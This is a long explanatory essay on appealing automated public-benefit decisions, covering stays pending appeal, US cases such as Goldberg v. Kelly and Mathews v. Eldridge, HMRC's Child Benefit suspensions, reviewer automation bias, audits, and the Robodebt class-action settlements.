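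Other faults would not appear in any individual's letter. The US District Court for the District of Idaho described in 2016 how the state had built its budget program. The state started with 3,512 records, discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong and ended up with 733 that the software could use. One of the rejected records gave a participant a budget of $24 million. A state manager estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the program allowed, but the state had never checked how many budgets were too low. Before the state abolished one form of human reconsideration, officials raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, though these may have been the worst cases.

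The state could have told K.S. exactly which factors lowered her budget without mentioning any of this, and that precision would probably have made the figure look more reliable than it was. The plaintiffs learned about the discarded records because their lawyers could question the state's analyst under oath. The court ordered the state to pay $400,234 for four years of those lawyers' work.

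## What happens to the person while the appeal is pending

Even with a clear letter, Anna may have to manage without her child allowance until an official reads her objection. A stay, which is a rule or order that stops a decision from taking effect while an appeal is pending, would keep the agency paying her until somebody had considered the bus ticket.

Stays weaken one of the best arguments for routine review, that a reversal on appeal often comes too late to repair the harm. If payments continue during the appeal, there is little harm to repair, at least for people who object in time. But a stay can only preserve what somebody already has, so it doesn't help new applicants who are turned down.

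### A hearing before welfare stops

The leading case for hearing people before a decision takes effect is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), brought by twenty New Yorkers on welfare after officials stopped their payments or threatened to. In New York City, a caseworker had to discuss any doubts about eligibility with the recipient, and a supervisor had to approve a proposal to end the payments. The recipient then got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. Recipients could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. If the official upheld the proposal, the payments stopped at once, and recipients could get a full hearing before an independent state officer only afterwards. The regulations required that hearing within ten working days, but the authorities conceded in court that they did not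 meet their time limits.

New York therefore already had routine human review, and the Court still found the procedure unconstitutional. The city argued that most people accept the end of their payments without a challenge, so stopping payments before a hearing saves money and avoids unnecessary hearings. Supporters of appeals make much the same argument about automated decisions today. The Court replied that stopping welfare during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and that someone who has to look for food and rent money is in a worse position to fight the case. If that is right, stopping payments first causes hardship and also makes people less likely to appeal and less likely to win.

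The Court required a hearing only if the recipient wanted one. The hearing had to be in person, with a chance to question witnesses, before an impartial official who had not taken part in the original decision. A state could skip it by continuing to pay benefits until the full hearing. In effect, the Court accepted appeal on request, as long as the appeal came before benefits stopped.

Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would have to keep paying people who were defrauding it and had no money for it to recover. He also predicted that agencies would admit new people to welfare more slowly if they could not easily remove them. The second objection is serious because people waiting for a first payment are often as poor as those already receiving benefits, and no stay protects them.

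### Eldridge's disability benefits

Six years later the Court declined to extend the rule to disability insurance. George Eldridge had drawn benefits since 1968. According to the opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge* on FindLaw, the state agency sent him a questionnaire in 1972 and obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended, gave its reasons, and offered him time to send more evidence. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. His benefits ended that July, and he sued, claiming a right to a hearing before termination.

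The Court weighed three factors, which American judges still use:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and work that extra safeguards would involve.

On the first factor, the Court found that disability insurance does not depend on financial need, so Eldridge probably had less to lose than someone on welfare. It accepted that the hardship could still be significant, since a final decision after a hearing took more than a year. On the second, it reasoned that doctors' written reports settle most disability cases, whereas a welfare case often depends on whether officials believe the claimant. On the third, it said that the money for extra hearings and undeserved payments might come from other claimants.

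Eldridge was worse off than the typical recipient the Court had in mind. Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that after the benefits stopped, the family lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. The majority held that the typical case, not the exception, should determine the procedure.

The two sides also cited very different reversal figures, which depended on what they counted.

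| Reversals counted | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed after reconsideration had failed | Reconsidered decisions that people appealed | 58.6% |
| Decisions changed at any stage | All refusals of benefits | 12.2% |
| Decisions changed after reconsideration had failed | All refusals of benefits | 3.3% |

Officials or judges reversed about 122 of every 1,000 refusals. About 89 of those reversals came at reconsideration, where half of all decisions took two months or less, and 33 came later. The Court considered the 58.6% reversal rate an overstatement because it left out everyone who did not go beyond reconsideration. It preferred 3.3% as a measure of how many people faced the long wait. But it gave none of the figures much weight, because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage and the agency arranged fresh medical examinations in 30% to 40% of appealed cases.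 The Court also treated 12.2% as the overall error rate, although that figure leaves out wrong refusals that nobody appealed.

Anna's case is stronger than Eldridge's on one of the three factors and perhaps no weaker on the others. Her allowance, like his benefit, does not depend on poverty. But a missing flight record is much weaker evidence than two medical reports, and Eldridge had a warning, reasons and time to answer before he lost any money. *Mathews* therefore gives little support to an agency that stops payments before the recipient has a chance to respond.

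### Who has to ask for the stay

Medicaid follows *Goldberg* fairly closely. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Maintaining services*, the state normally has to continue services if the patient requests a hearing before the date the cut takes effect. The state can give as little as ten days' notice, or five in some cases. Someone who opens the letter on the twelfth day may still be able to appeal but will lose the care in the meantime.

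The rule also has an exception that lets the state stop services before the decision if the hearing establishes that the only issue is one of law or policy (FindLaw, *Maintaining services*). A patient may therefore lose her care while disputing the rule behind the cut, though she would keep it if she were disputing an assessor's note about her health. This exception is odd because a wrong rule can affect thousands of patients, while a wrong note affects one.

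Under section 80 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure, an objection normally suspends an official decision. The exceptions include taxes, urgent police orders and cases covered by special legislation, and an authority can also order immediate enforcement in the public interest. The affected person can then ask a court to restore the suspension. Special legislation on basic income support for jobseekers, for example, lets the authority cut the benefit despite an objection. Germany therefore withholds automatic suspension from some of the people who, on the reasoning in *Goldberg*, need it most.

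In the Netherlands, by contrast, an objection or appeal does not suspend the decision unless other legislation provides for it, under article 6:16 of the General Administrative Law Act. People with an urgent interest can ask a judge for interim relief, but they then have to start a second procedure while they are still learning how the first one works.

Australia made a limited concession in 2017, when the department behind Robodebt began pausing recovery of disputed debts while it reviewed them. A stay is easiest to justify for debts, since waiting usually only delays repayment to the state.

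### The families whose payments HMRC stopped

Under its travel data scheme, HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. It told the National Audit Office that it did this because it had done the same in similar small-scale exercises and benefit law gave it the discretion. It knew the scheme would catch some eligible families, but expected them to face only a "small additional administrational burden". About three in five of the claimants whose payments it stopped turned out to be eligible.

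The proportion was far higher in Northern Ireland, where 744 of the 826 claimants (90%) were eligible, according to Marks. Elsewhere, The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes Michael Boylan, who flew from London to France for Easter with his wife and daughter and came home by ferry.

HMRC had completed its enquiries for 76% of the eligible families by mid-November 2025 and for 93% by the end of December, which left roughly 1,000 families waiting into the new year. It backdated the payments, and by April 2026 it had also paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each. Nearly all the families who had gone without payments therefore received only the money HMRC already owed them.

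Since March 2026 HMRC has waited a month for a reply before suspending payments, then allowed another month before deciding. It has also reduced the required evidence from four items to two. This is a delay before the suspension, and it ends when HMRC decides. A claimant who loses and asks for a reconsideration gets payments again only if HMRC changes its decision.

By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed enquiries concerned ineligible claimants, an improvement on 39% in the first rollout. The true improvement may be larger, because ineligible cases took longer to close last time.

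### Who bears the cost of a mistake

Under HMRC's rates for 2026–27, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week in Child Benefit. Suppose an agency doubts the eligibility of 10,000 such families, 6,000 of them are in fact eligible, and each case takes eight weeks to settle. Each family then has £359.60 at stake. Suppose also that 5,400 of the eligible families and 1,000 of the others would object straight away if the agency offered to continue payments to those who did.

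| Rule (invented figures) | Eligible families who go without | Money withheld from them | Money paid to ineligible families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all payments at once | 6,000 | £2.16 million | £0 |
| Continue payments to those who object in time | 600 | £0.22 million | £0.36 million |
| Continue all payments until the decision | 0 | £0 | £1.44 million |

A pound withheld from an eligible family does not count the same as a pound paid to an ineligible one, because the eligible family should eventually get its money. Let w now stand for the share of suspected families who are eligible, L for the harm of withholding one pound from an eligible family for the eight weeks, and u for the share of undeserved payments that the state never recovers. Stopping all payments does less harm than continuing them all only if

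w × L < (1 − w) × u

Even if the state recovers nothing, so that u is 1, L would have to be below 67p in the example. L is well below this for a family that can borrow the money, since borrowing a pound for eight weeks at 40% annual interest costs about 6p. For a family that loses its home over a few hundred pounds of rent, L is many times higher. The judges in *Goldberg* and *Mathews* reached different results largely because they made different assumptions about L.

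The answer also depends on how carefully the agency has checked before it acts. HMRC expected about 64% of cases to be ineligible. On that forecast, stopping payments first would have been the less harmful rule for any L up to £1.78. With the actual share of 39%, that limit fell to 64p. HMRC's case for immediate suspension therefore became much weaker when it moved the payroll check to the end.

### Objections to paying in the meantime

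The majority in *Goldberg* conceded that the state would probably never recover the money it paid to ineligible people during an appeal, since most of them have nothing a court could seize. But the agency controls how quickly it decides appeals, and in the example, settling each case in four weeks instead of eight would halve the £1.44 million. If payments continue, the agency pays for each week of its own delay, whereas if they stop before the appeal is decided, a slow review costs it nothing and may even save money when claimants give up.

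A stay also gives people a reason to appeal when they know they will lose. In the earlier example, Anna's neighbour Paul, who really did move abroad, had no reason to appeal because an appeal cost 300 euros and was worth only 100 to him. If the agency also pays him 360 euros during the review and never gets it back, appealing is worth about 460 euros to him, and he appeals. *Mathews* similarly predicted that most claimants would use every stage of appeal if full benefits continued until the end. The sorting that makes appeals efficient in Shavell's model would then largely disappear.

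People whose benefits continue during an appeal may have to repay the money if they lose. Medicaid permits this, but only for services that continued because of the appeal, as Jane Perkins explains for the National Health Law Program. Some states extend this power to private companies. The Oklahoma Health Care Authority's *Obligation to pay costs of services* lets the contractors that run the state's Medicaid plans recover these costs from a member who loses.

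But the risk of repayment also deters people with a good case. K.S., the Idaho woman whose care budget fell by about $8,700 a year, could not tell from the state's papers whether the cut was a mistake. A patient in her position who kept the old budget during a year-long appeal and lost could owe the whole $8,700. Even with an 80% chance of winning, someone without savings might sensibly decide not to risk it. Patients who accept the cut while they appeal avoid the debt, but they have to live with the smaller budget until the appeal is decided.

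US disability benefits law offers a compromise. According to FindLaw, the government may not recover overpaid benefits from someone who was "without fault" if doing so would be unfair or defeat the purpose of the programme. A similar rule for stays would let an agency recover the money from Paul, who knew he had moved, but not from someone who honestly misunderstood the law. The rule would work best if the letter explained it, because people who are afraid of the debt decide whether to appeal before anyone assesses their honesty.

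### A stay for decisions that no human has made

A cheaper option is to grant an automatic stay only when no human has considered the case. If Anna objected, her allowance would continue until an official had looked at her evidence. The stay would end when the official made a decision, even if she went on to a tribunal. If officials dealt with each objection within a week, the agency in the example would pay £44,950 to the 1,000 ineligible families who objected, instead of about £360,000. Paul would gain only a week's money, which is probably not worth the trouble.

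Suspending an automated decision until an official reviews it is easy to justify. An agency that saves money by leaving out the official should not be able to make the claimant bear the consequences, and it can end the stay at any time by assigning an official to the case. The UK's Article 22C does not provide for a stay, but ministers could probably introduce one under Article 22D, which lets them add safeguards. Any stay would need exceptions for emergencies. In *Goldberg*, the Court accepted that officials may seize spoiled food before they hear the owner, and a ride-hailing platform that receives a credible report of an assault by a driver can't leave that driver on the road for a week.

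The main weakness of an automatic stay for decisions made without a human is that an agency could avoid it by having an official approve each decision. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because its staff suspended the payments manually. If that is correct, the stay would not have helped any of the families in HMRC's scheme. A better trigger might be the agency's failure to check the computer's match against independent evidence before acting. HMRC did not make that check in the first rollout.

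Under either trigger, people would still have to object before the payments stop. In the example, 600 eligible families don't object, so they would lose their money even with a stay.

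## Whether human review works better on appeal

Even if the agency keeps paying Anna while she appeals, the official who reads her objection can still get it wrong. In the invented examples so far, people with a wrong decision had an 80% chance of winning an appeal, while officials who checked every case in advance noticed only 30% of the errors. But the same officials may do both jobs. If they corrected only 40% of the errors brought to them on appeal, 75% of wronged claimants would have to appeal, instead of 37.5%, for appeals to correct as many errors as the routine check.

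### What an appeal changes for the reviewer

An official who checks Anna's file in advance has to guess what might be wrong with it. On appeal he knows where to look, because she has told him she came home by bus and he has her ticket and payslips. He also has fewer files, so he can spend an hour on each instead of three minutes.

Appeals can also contain a higher share of wrong decisions than routine review does. In the earlier example, an official who approved every cut in advance was right 90% of the time. The 2,800 appeals included 1,000 wrong cuts, so an official who upheld every cut would be right only 64% of the time. If 37.5% of the wronged claimants appealed, he would be wrong in two cases out of three. Upholding every cut would then no longer be the sensible default, at least if somebody told him about his mistakes. This advantage disappears if people with weak cases appeal as often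 as people with strong ones, because 90% of the cuts he reviews would then be correct, as in the routine check.

Real objections are often less clear than Anna's. *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), commissioned by the Department for Work and Pensions, draws on interviews with 37 people who had claimed PIP, the department's disability benefit. Seventeen had asked the department to reconsider its decision. People were most likely to ask when they felt that the assessment did not reflect their daily lives, and some wanted to complain more than to change the result. Some claimants had wrongly assumed that the department would contact their doctor, and others struggled to print and post evidence. A reviewer who receives a complaint but no documents knows little more than the first official did.

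### The program's answer is still on the file

A reviewer on appeal can be as prone to automation bias as one who checks every case. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, whatever their experience. No patient had contested the suggestions, so the experiment resembles routine review more than an appeal. But it suggests that expertise alone won't prevent automation bias in a reviewer who can see the system's conclusion.

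The EDPS adds that people may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. An appeal doesn't remove that fear. If an official restores the allowance of Anna's neighbour Paul, who really did emigrate, the official is clearly responsible for the mistake. If he wrongly upholds Anna's cut, he has only agreed with the program, and she may give up. Managers can make this worse by setting targets for closed cases, since justifying a reversal and working out the arrears takes longer than confirming the original decision.

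An agency can't hide from the reviewer that the program decided against Anna, because that is why she is appealing. But it could give him the flight and payroll records and withhold the program's conclusion about them until he has written down what the evidence shows. To test whether this helps, the agency could assign appeals at random to reviewers who see the program's reasoning from the start and reviewers who see it only at the end. Both groups would receive about the same share of wrong decisions, so a clear difference in reversal rates would mean the program's reasoning was influencing the reviewers. The agency would still need to re-examine a sample of cases to learn which group was right more often.

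### Reconsideration and the tribunal

PIP allows a comparison between internal and independent review, because claimants must ask the department to reconsider before they can go to the tribunal. The department then reviews the whole case, including any new evidence and the report in which a health professional recommended a score. That recommendation comes from a person instead of a program, but the internal reviewer is in a similar position to an official reconsidering a computer's decision.

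The table shows DWP's figures for decisions from 2021 to 2025. Award reviews are decisions about people who already receive the benefit.

| What happened | First decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The department changed the award on reconsideration | 16% of reconsiderations | 28% of reconsiderations |
| The department gave way after the claimant appealed but before the hearing | 19% of appeals | 45% of appeals |
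| The tribunal overturned the decision | 65% of cases heard | 80% of cases heard |

By a rough estimate, the department's internal reconsideration produced only about two-fifths of the changes that claimants eventually won. Of every 1,000 reconsiderations of first decisions, the department changed the decision in 160. About 340 led to an appeal. The department changed its decision in about 65 of those before the hearing, and the tribunal overturned roughly another 150.

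That doesn't prove that the internal reviewers misjudged the other three-fifths. Some claimants may have brought new evidence to the tribunal or explained in person what the form had not made clear. Some people may also be counted twice, because they won a small increase on reconsideration and a larger one later. But the count leaves out people with a good case who stopped after reconsideration.

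The cases in which the department gave way before the hearing are especially revealing, because it had already reviewed and confirmed nearly all of these decisions. New evidence may explain some of the changes, but the share of appeals in which the department gave way varies a great deal over time. For first decisions, it fell from 37% in 2020–21 to 17% in 2024–25, so the department's own practice probably matters as well as the strength of the cases. Shavell's argument that the threat of an appeal disciplines decision-makers may also apply here, since an internal reviewer has less reason to look again if no tribunal can overturn the decision.

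DWP's recent figures do not show that reviewers uphold more decisions when they are under pressure to work faster. In the three months to April 2026, the department completed 91,000 reconsiderations of all kinds, 42% more than a year earlier. The median wait for new claims fell by 36 days to 43 days. The department changed 26% of awards, close to its five-year average of 28%. However, a shorter queue doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers spent less time on each file.

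An independent tribunal can also fall behind when appeals increase. According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly April to June 2026* (2026), new social security and child support appeals in the UK rose by 55% in a year, while the number the tribunal completed rose by 9%. The backlog grew by 63%. Claimants won 60% of the cases that reached a hearing, the same share as a year before.

A reviewer needs more than a separate employer to be independent. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that the provider of a system should not decide which complaints a reviewer may hear, that the reviewer needs guaranteed access to the record, and that people must be able to see how a decision leads to a remedy. Without these safeguards, the public learns from appeals that "'process' is a performance". The UK's Article 22C guarantees little of this, since it lets an organisation's own staff carry out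 the review.

### What people make of appeals

People can feel that an appeal treated them fairly even if the reviewer got it wrong, and research on perceptions mostly measures that feeling. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, an experiment that also appears in Yurrita Semperena's thesis, 267 participants judged loan decisions. Explanations and the chance to appeal made the process seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. In their comments, participants wanted human involvement but also a quick decision, and enough information to understand the result without being overwhelmed.

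An online experiment by Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios in 2020 tested several forms of appeal against a social media platform's moderation decisions. None made the decisions seem fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal. Some participants objected to automated moderation itself or to the platform's inconsistency, which a review of one post cannot resolve.

The largest of these experiments suggests that people value appeals for more than correcting errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered safeguards such as an explanation or a human review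 after a rejection.

Offering a human review raised the chance that job seekers chose a system by 15.6 percentage points. Having a human make the decision with help from AI raised it by about 27 points compared with AI deciding alone, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. For these job seekers, then, a right to appeal only partly made up for the loss of a human decision. However, they were choosing between descriptions, and no employer had actually rejected them.

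Offering an appeal improved respondents' view of a system about as much when it wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants as when it rejected 10%, which suggests that people don't want appeals only to correct errors. However, respondents weren't told how well the reviews worked, so some may have assumed that a bad employer's reviewers would be bad too. The result also fits older research, cited by Wang and colleagues, in which people judged a procedure fairer if they could have their say, even when it was too late to change the decision. An organisation could therefore win approval for an appeals process that corrects almost no errors.

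People's preference for a human reviewer is also weak evidence that humans review better. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people trusted identical assessments less when they came from an algorithm. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that people prefer human reviewers partly because they think humans are easier to influence. In their online study, the preference was stronger among people who like to control their own lives. A reviewer who is open to influence can help Anna by responding to her bus ticket, but may also help Paul if he tells a good story.

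### Could a machine decide the appeal?

Speed is one argument for letting a program decide appeals. In a 2022 study by Lyons and others, which Wang and colleagues summarise, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. A program that searched the payroll records could settle Anna's appeal in seconds. Language models can also read a letter of objection, so a program can now consider information that doesn't fit on a form.

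People may also be poorly equipped to find a program's mistakes. In their study of the Australian consultation, Lyons and colleagues point out that the existing procedures were designed to catch human errors and biases. Few submissions asked whether these procedures would work for decisions by opaque algorithms. An official can understand a bus ticket but may have no idea whether a credit model has given too much weight to someone's postcode.

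But Lyons and colleagues expect automated review to face the same objections as the original automated decisions, including that it ignores individual circumstances and people's dignity. Automated review may also repeat the original mistake. If the program that reviews Anna's appeal relies on the same flight records as the one that stopped her allowance, it will confirm the cut however sophisticated it is. French law forbids public authorities from deciding administrative appeals by computer alone, and the ICO's draft guidance requires a human reviewer if the person asks for one.

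A compromise would let a program grant appeals but never refuse them. If it could confirm from payroll records that 600 of the 2,800 people who appealed were entitled to their money, officials would have 2,200 cases left to decide. The program should rely only on records it obtains itself, since someone appealing might forge a payslip. HMRC came close to this in 2025, when it automatically restored payments to many families after bringing back a simplified payroll check.

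### Checking the reviewers

The ICO's draft guidance sets out what an organisation should expect of a human reviewer. An auditor could check most of these conditions on paper, but not whether the reviewer thought about the case.

| Condition in the draft | What an auditor can check | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can change the decision | Written powers and how often reviewers use them | Reviewers are afraid to use their powers |
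| The reviewer understands the system and its limits | Training records and results on test cases | The training doesn't cover the actual fault |
| The reviewer has the data the system used | A log of the files the reviewer opened | The reviewer opened them without reading them |
| The reviewer considers new evidence | Whether the written decision answers the evidence | A standard paragraph dismisses every payslip |
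| The organisation records the review and answers in time | The record and its dates | The answer is prompt and wrong |

Courts may treat documented procedures as evidence of human involvement. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's local councils, describes an Austrian case in which the court had to decide whether a process was "solely" automated. The controls that counted against that finding included staff training in independent assessment, record keeping, discussion of the results with the people concerned and a right to independent review. These controls were evidence that people took part in the decisions, but they did not show how often those people were right.

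The ICO treats frequent reversals as a possible sign of a faulty system, but rare reversals are just as suspect, since they may mean either that the system is accurate or that reviewers approve everything. An agency can tell which by having independent experts reread a random sample of rejected appeals. Suppose reviewers reverse 500 cuts, all correctly, and uphold 1,000. If the experts reread 100 of the upheld cuts and find 30 wrong, the reviewers probably missed about 300 errors. They would have corrected 500 of about 800 wrong decisions, or 62.5%, well below the 80% in the earlier examples.

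## When the same error hits thousands of people

Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake corrects only the case they are reviewing. That is enough for isolated errors. If a clerk attaches a stranger's flight to Anna's record, nobody else has the same problem, and one successful appeal solves it. But an error can also be systemic, where one flaw in the data, rule or model makes many decisions wrong in the same way. Anna's agency overlooks journeys home by land, so it will make the same mistake about others who fly back to the airport across the border and finish the trip by land.

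Suppose this flaw has caused 10,000 wrong cuts. At an hour per appeal, officials would need 10,000 hours to correct them all, whereas a programmer could probably remove the cause in a few days. With the take-up and success rate given earlier, 9,200 of the cuts would stand. The agency would also keep making wrong cuts, because an ordinary appeal doesn't oblige it to look at anyone else's file.

An agency can protect a faulty system by conceding to the people who complain. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, analysed 43 disputes over AI systems. In one, Arkansas used an algorithm to allocate Medicaid home care, and nearly half of the recipients lost a substantial share of their hours. The state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted auditing or changing the algorithm, and it dropped the system only after lawsuits and a public outcry. The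 Australian department did much the same with people who won their Robodebt cases at the tribunal.

### A right to a well-calibrated system

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) would give people what he tentatively calls a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the program making the decision must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance. Huq leaves it to later work to define when a program also respects due process, privacy and equality.

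He doubts that individuals can keep powerful organisations in check by using their rights. He thinks it takes "heroic assumptions" to believe that scattered and vulnerable people will act together and correct an imbalance of power. He also thinks individuals may be too erratic a safeguard against careless reliance on machines, and suggests frequent audits instead.

Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* applies this argument to appeals. Better-off families are more likely to appeal against a predicted exam grade, whether or not it is wrong, and some will win increases they don't deserve. In an invented example, a program grades 500 pupils at a well-off school and 500 at a poor one. It marks 100 of them too low and the rest correctly. Reviewers raise 80% of the wrong grades that pupils appeal against, but also 20% of the correct ones.

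| Invented figures | Well-off school | Poor school |
|---|---|---|
| Grades too low before appeals | 20 | 80 |
| Appeals against wrong grades | 15 | 10 |
| Appeals against correct grades | 100 | 10 |
| Grades too low after appeals | 8 | 72 |
| Grades too high after appeals | 20 | 2 |

The number of wrong grades rises from 100 to 102, and the poor school is further behind than before. In general, appeals reduce the number of errors only if

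W × r > C × q

where W and C are the numbers of appeals against wrong and correct decisions, and r and q are, as before, the chances that a reviewer changes a wrong and a correct one. In the example, reviewers correct 20 grades and spoil 22.

Psyche recommends a mandatory audit or an ombudsman over individual lawsuits. The review would cover how often a program errs, which groups bear the errors and whether its designers can justify their choices. Michigan's unemployment benefit system, MiDAS, shows what an audit could find. Michigan introduced it in October 2013, and by 2015 an algorithm in it had marked 40,195 claims as fraudulent. Because the state imposes large penalties for benefit fraud, the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million. An investigation found that about 85% of the accusations, or roughly 34,000, were false, so an auditor who had pulled 20 of those files at random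 would have found about 17 false accusations.

The essay also claims that adding human review to even a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes, a finding it traces to a 1954 paper by the psychologist Paul Meehl. But in its figures for Michigan, staff who worked with MiDAS were wrong about 44% of the time, which is less often than MiDAS alone. The staff may have handled different kinds of claims, and 44% is still a terrible result. But the research that began with Meehl compared human judgement with statistical prediction, and a reviewer who reads Anna's bus ticket is checking a fact that the program lacked, not making a prediction.

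Even a well-calibrated system will make some errors. If only 1% of 100,000 cuts were wrong, an auditor might well approve the program, but 1,000 families would still need somebody to restore their money. Audits can also fail, as when officials misled Australia's Ombudsman about Robodebt. By then, tribunal members had already begun to see the flaw in individual cases. Auditors could use appeals as a warning, as long as they account for some people being more likely to appeal than others.

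### Suing once for everybody

A class action lets one person or a few people challenge a whole system in court on behalf of a group whose claims raise the same question. In Australia's Robodebt case, people belonged to the group unless they opted out, so the lawyers also represented those who had never opened a letter from the department. The court can answer the common question once, for example whether averaged income can prove a debt. Its judgment, or a court-approved settlement, then binds everybody who stayed in the group.

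Class actions also make it worthwhile to dispute a debt of a few thousand dollars, because they spread the legal costs across many people. In the first Robodebt settlement, the lawyers' costs came to A$10.3 million, according to Services Australia's *Explaining class action settlement payments* (2022), or about A$27 for each of the roughly 381,000 people from whom the government had recovered money.

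### The two Robodebt settlements

Katherine Prygodicz and five others sued the Australian government over Robodebt on 19 November 2019. They claimed that it had been negligent and had unjustly enriched itself by taking money it had no right to. The parties settled in 2020 without a trial, and Justice Bernard Murphy approved a payment of A$112 million in June 2021. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) put the number of people in the class action at 648,000. The judge said that between "a stuff-up and a conspiracy" one should usually choose the stuff-up, and he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful.

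The government had promised in 2020 to refund the debts themselves, so the A$112 million was in effect interest. People who had paid more and gone without their money for longer received more. After costs, the payments averaged about A$267 for each person from whom the government had recovered money, compared with the average of about A$1,970 it had taken from each. The actual average payment may have been higher, because Services Australia says the shares also depended on how many people registered.

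The figures above suggest that about two in five members of the group got no money, although Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021) put the share at almost one-third in *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the government also promised not to pursue certain members for invalid debts and agreed to court declarations that some of its decisions were not valid.

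The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the applicants' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the group, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew or didn't care that an act was unlawful and would probably harm someone. The parties reached a new agreement after mediation in July 2025. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved it on 23 June 2026 and set the earlier settlement orders aside. Members keep what they received in 2022.

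| | 2021 settlement | 2026 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Unjust enrichment and negligence | The same, plus misfeasance in public office |
| Compensation | A$112 million, including legal costs | Up to A$475 million, with legal and administrative costs on top |
| Who can receive money | People from whom the government recovered money on averaged debts | Also people who never paid but can prove a loss, and some people close to members whose deaths a Robodebt contributed to |
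| Amount | About A$267 on average | Fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, or an individual assessment that may give more |
| Payment | 2022 | From October 2026, with individual assessments in 2028 |

The new settlement offers more than four times as much compensation as the old one, largely because a public inquiry uncovered evidence that had not come out in the lawsuit. A class action that settles early spares its members the risk and delay of a trial, but it can leave the most damaging evidence hidden. No court has decided the misfeasance claim. Justice Beach thought the case for it was even stronger from 2017 onwards, when the scheme's problems had become apparent, but he was judging whether a settlement was fair and did not have to rule on what each official knew.

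Take-up was low again at the payment stage. To receive anything under the new settlement, members had to register by March 2026, or by mid-May at the latest. By March about 116,000 had registered, a rate the judge put at around 34.4%. That is far higher than the share of people who took their Robodebts to the tribunal, but the settlement also binds members who didn't register, so they lose their claims without being paid. One objector warned that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register. Justice Beach accepted that many members plausibly struggle with "any kind of bureaucracy or officialdom", but considered registration justified because the settlement was complex.

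The administrators could have paid many members without being asked. For example, people who repaid a debt based wholly on averaging need no evidence to get the A$1,750, and the government has the records to identify them. However, paying that sum to all 381,000 people the government had recovered money from would have cost about A$667 million, more than the whole fund. Registration therefore makes larger payments possible for those who claim. It may also save the government money, because the government gets back whatever is left in the fund. If all 116,000 chose a fixed payment of A$1,750, they would receive A$203 million in total, though individual assessments could use up much of the rest of the fund.

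People who repaid nothing have to show that the debt caused them a loss before they can receive even A$1,000. Another objector complained that victims have to prove harm from a time when they were least able to pay for a doctor or keep records. The judge expected the administrators to be sensible about missing documents.

Payment is also slow. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October 2026, gives March 2027 as the expected end of the fixed payments and mid-2028 as the expected start of the individual ones. Somebody who received a demand in 2016 and chose an individual assessment may wait 12 years, much longer than an appeal that takes a year.

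### Who pays for a collective claim

Somebody has to bear the risk of losing a collective claim. In the first Robodebt case, the law firm Gordon Legal took that risk by working for no fee unless it won and promising to cover the government's costs if it lost. According to a summary by another law firm, Maurice Blackburn, Justice Murphy thought a commercial funder would probably not have supported the case.

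The attempt to reopen the settlement did have a funder, Omni Bridgeway, which had spent about A$5.9 million by May 2026. It asked for 15% of the compensation, or A$71.25 million, and Justice Beach allowed A$35 million, almost six times what it had spent. He accepted that without Omni Bridgeway, probably no other funder would have taken the case and members would have received nothing more. Funders can ask for a much larger share. IBTimes UK's *Australian Court Approves Toyota's A$750M Diesel Filter Settlement* reports that the funder sought 32.5% in a class action over Toyota's diesel filters, which settled for A$750 million in November 2026.

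The funder's A$35 million commission comes out of the members' compensation fund, but it may not reduce what they receive. Justice Beach expected the fund to cover individual claims at close to 100% of their assessed value. If it does, the commission mostly reduces the money left over to return to the government, which argued for a smaller commission.

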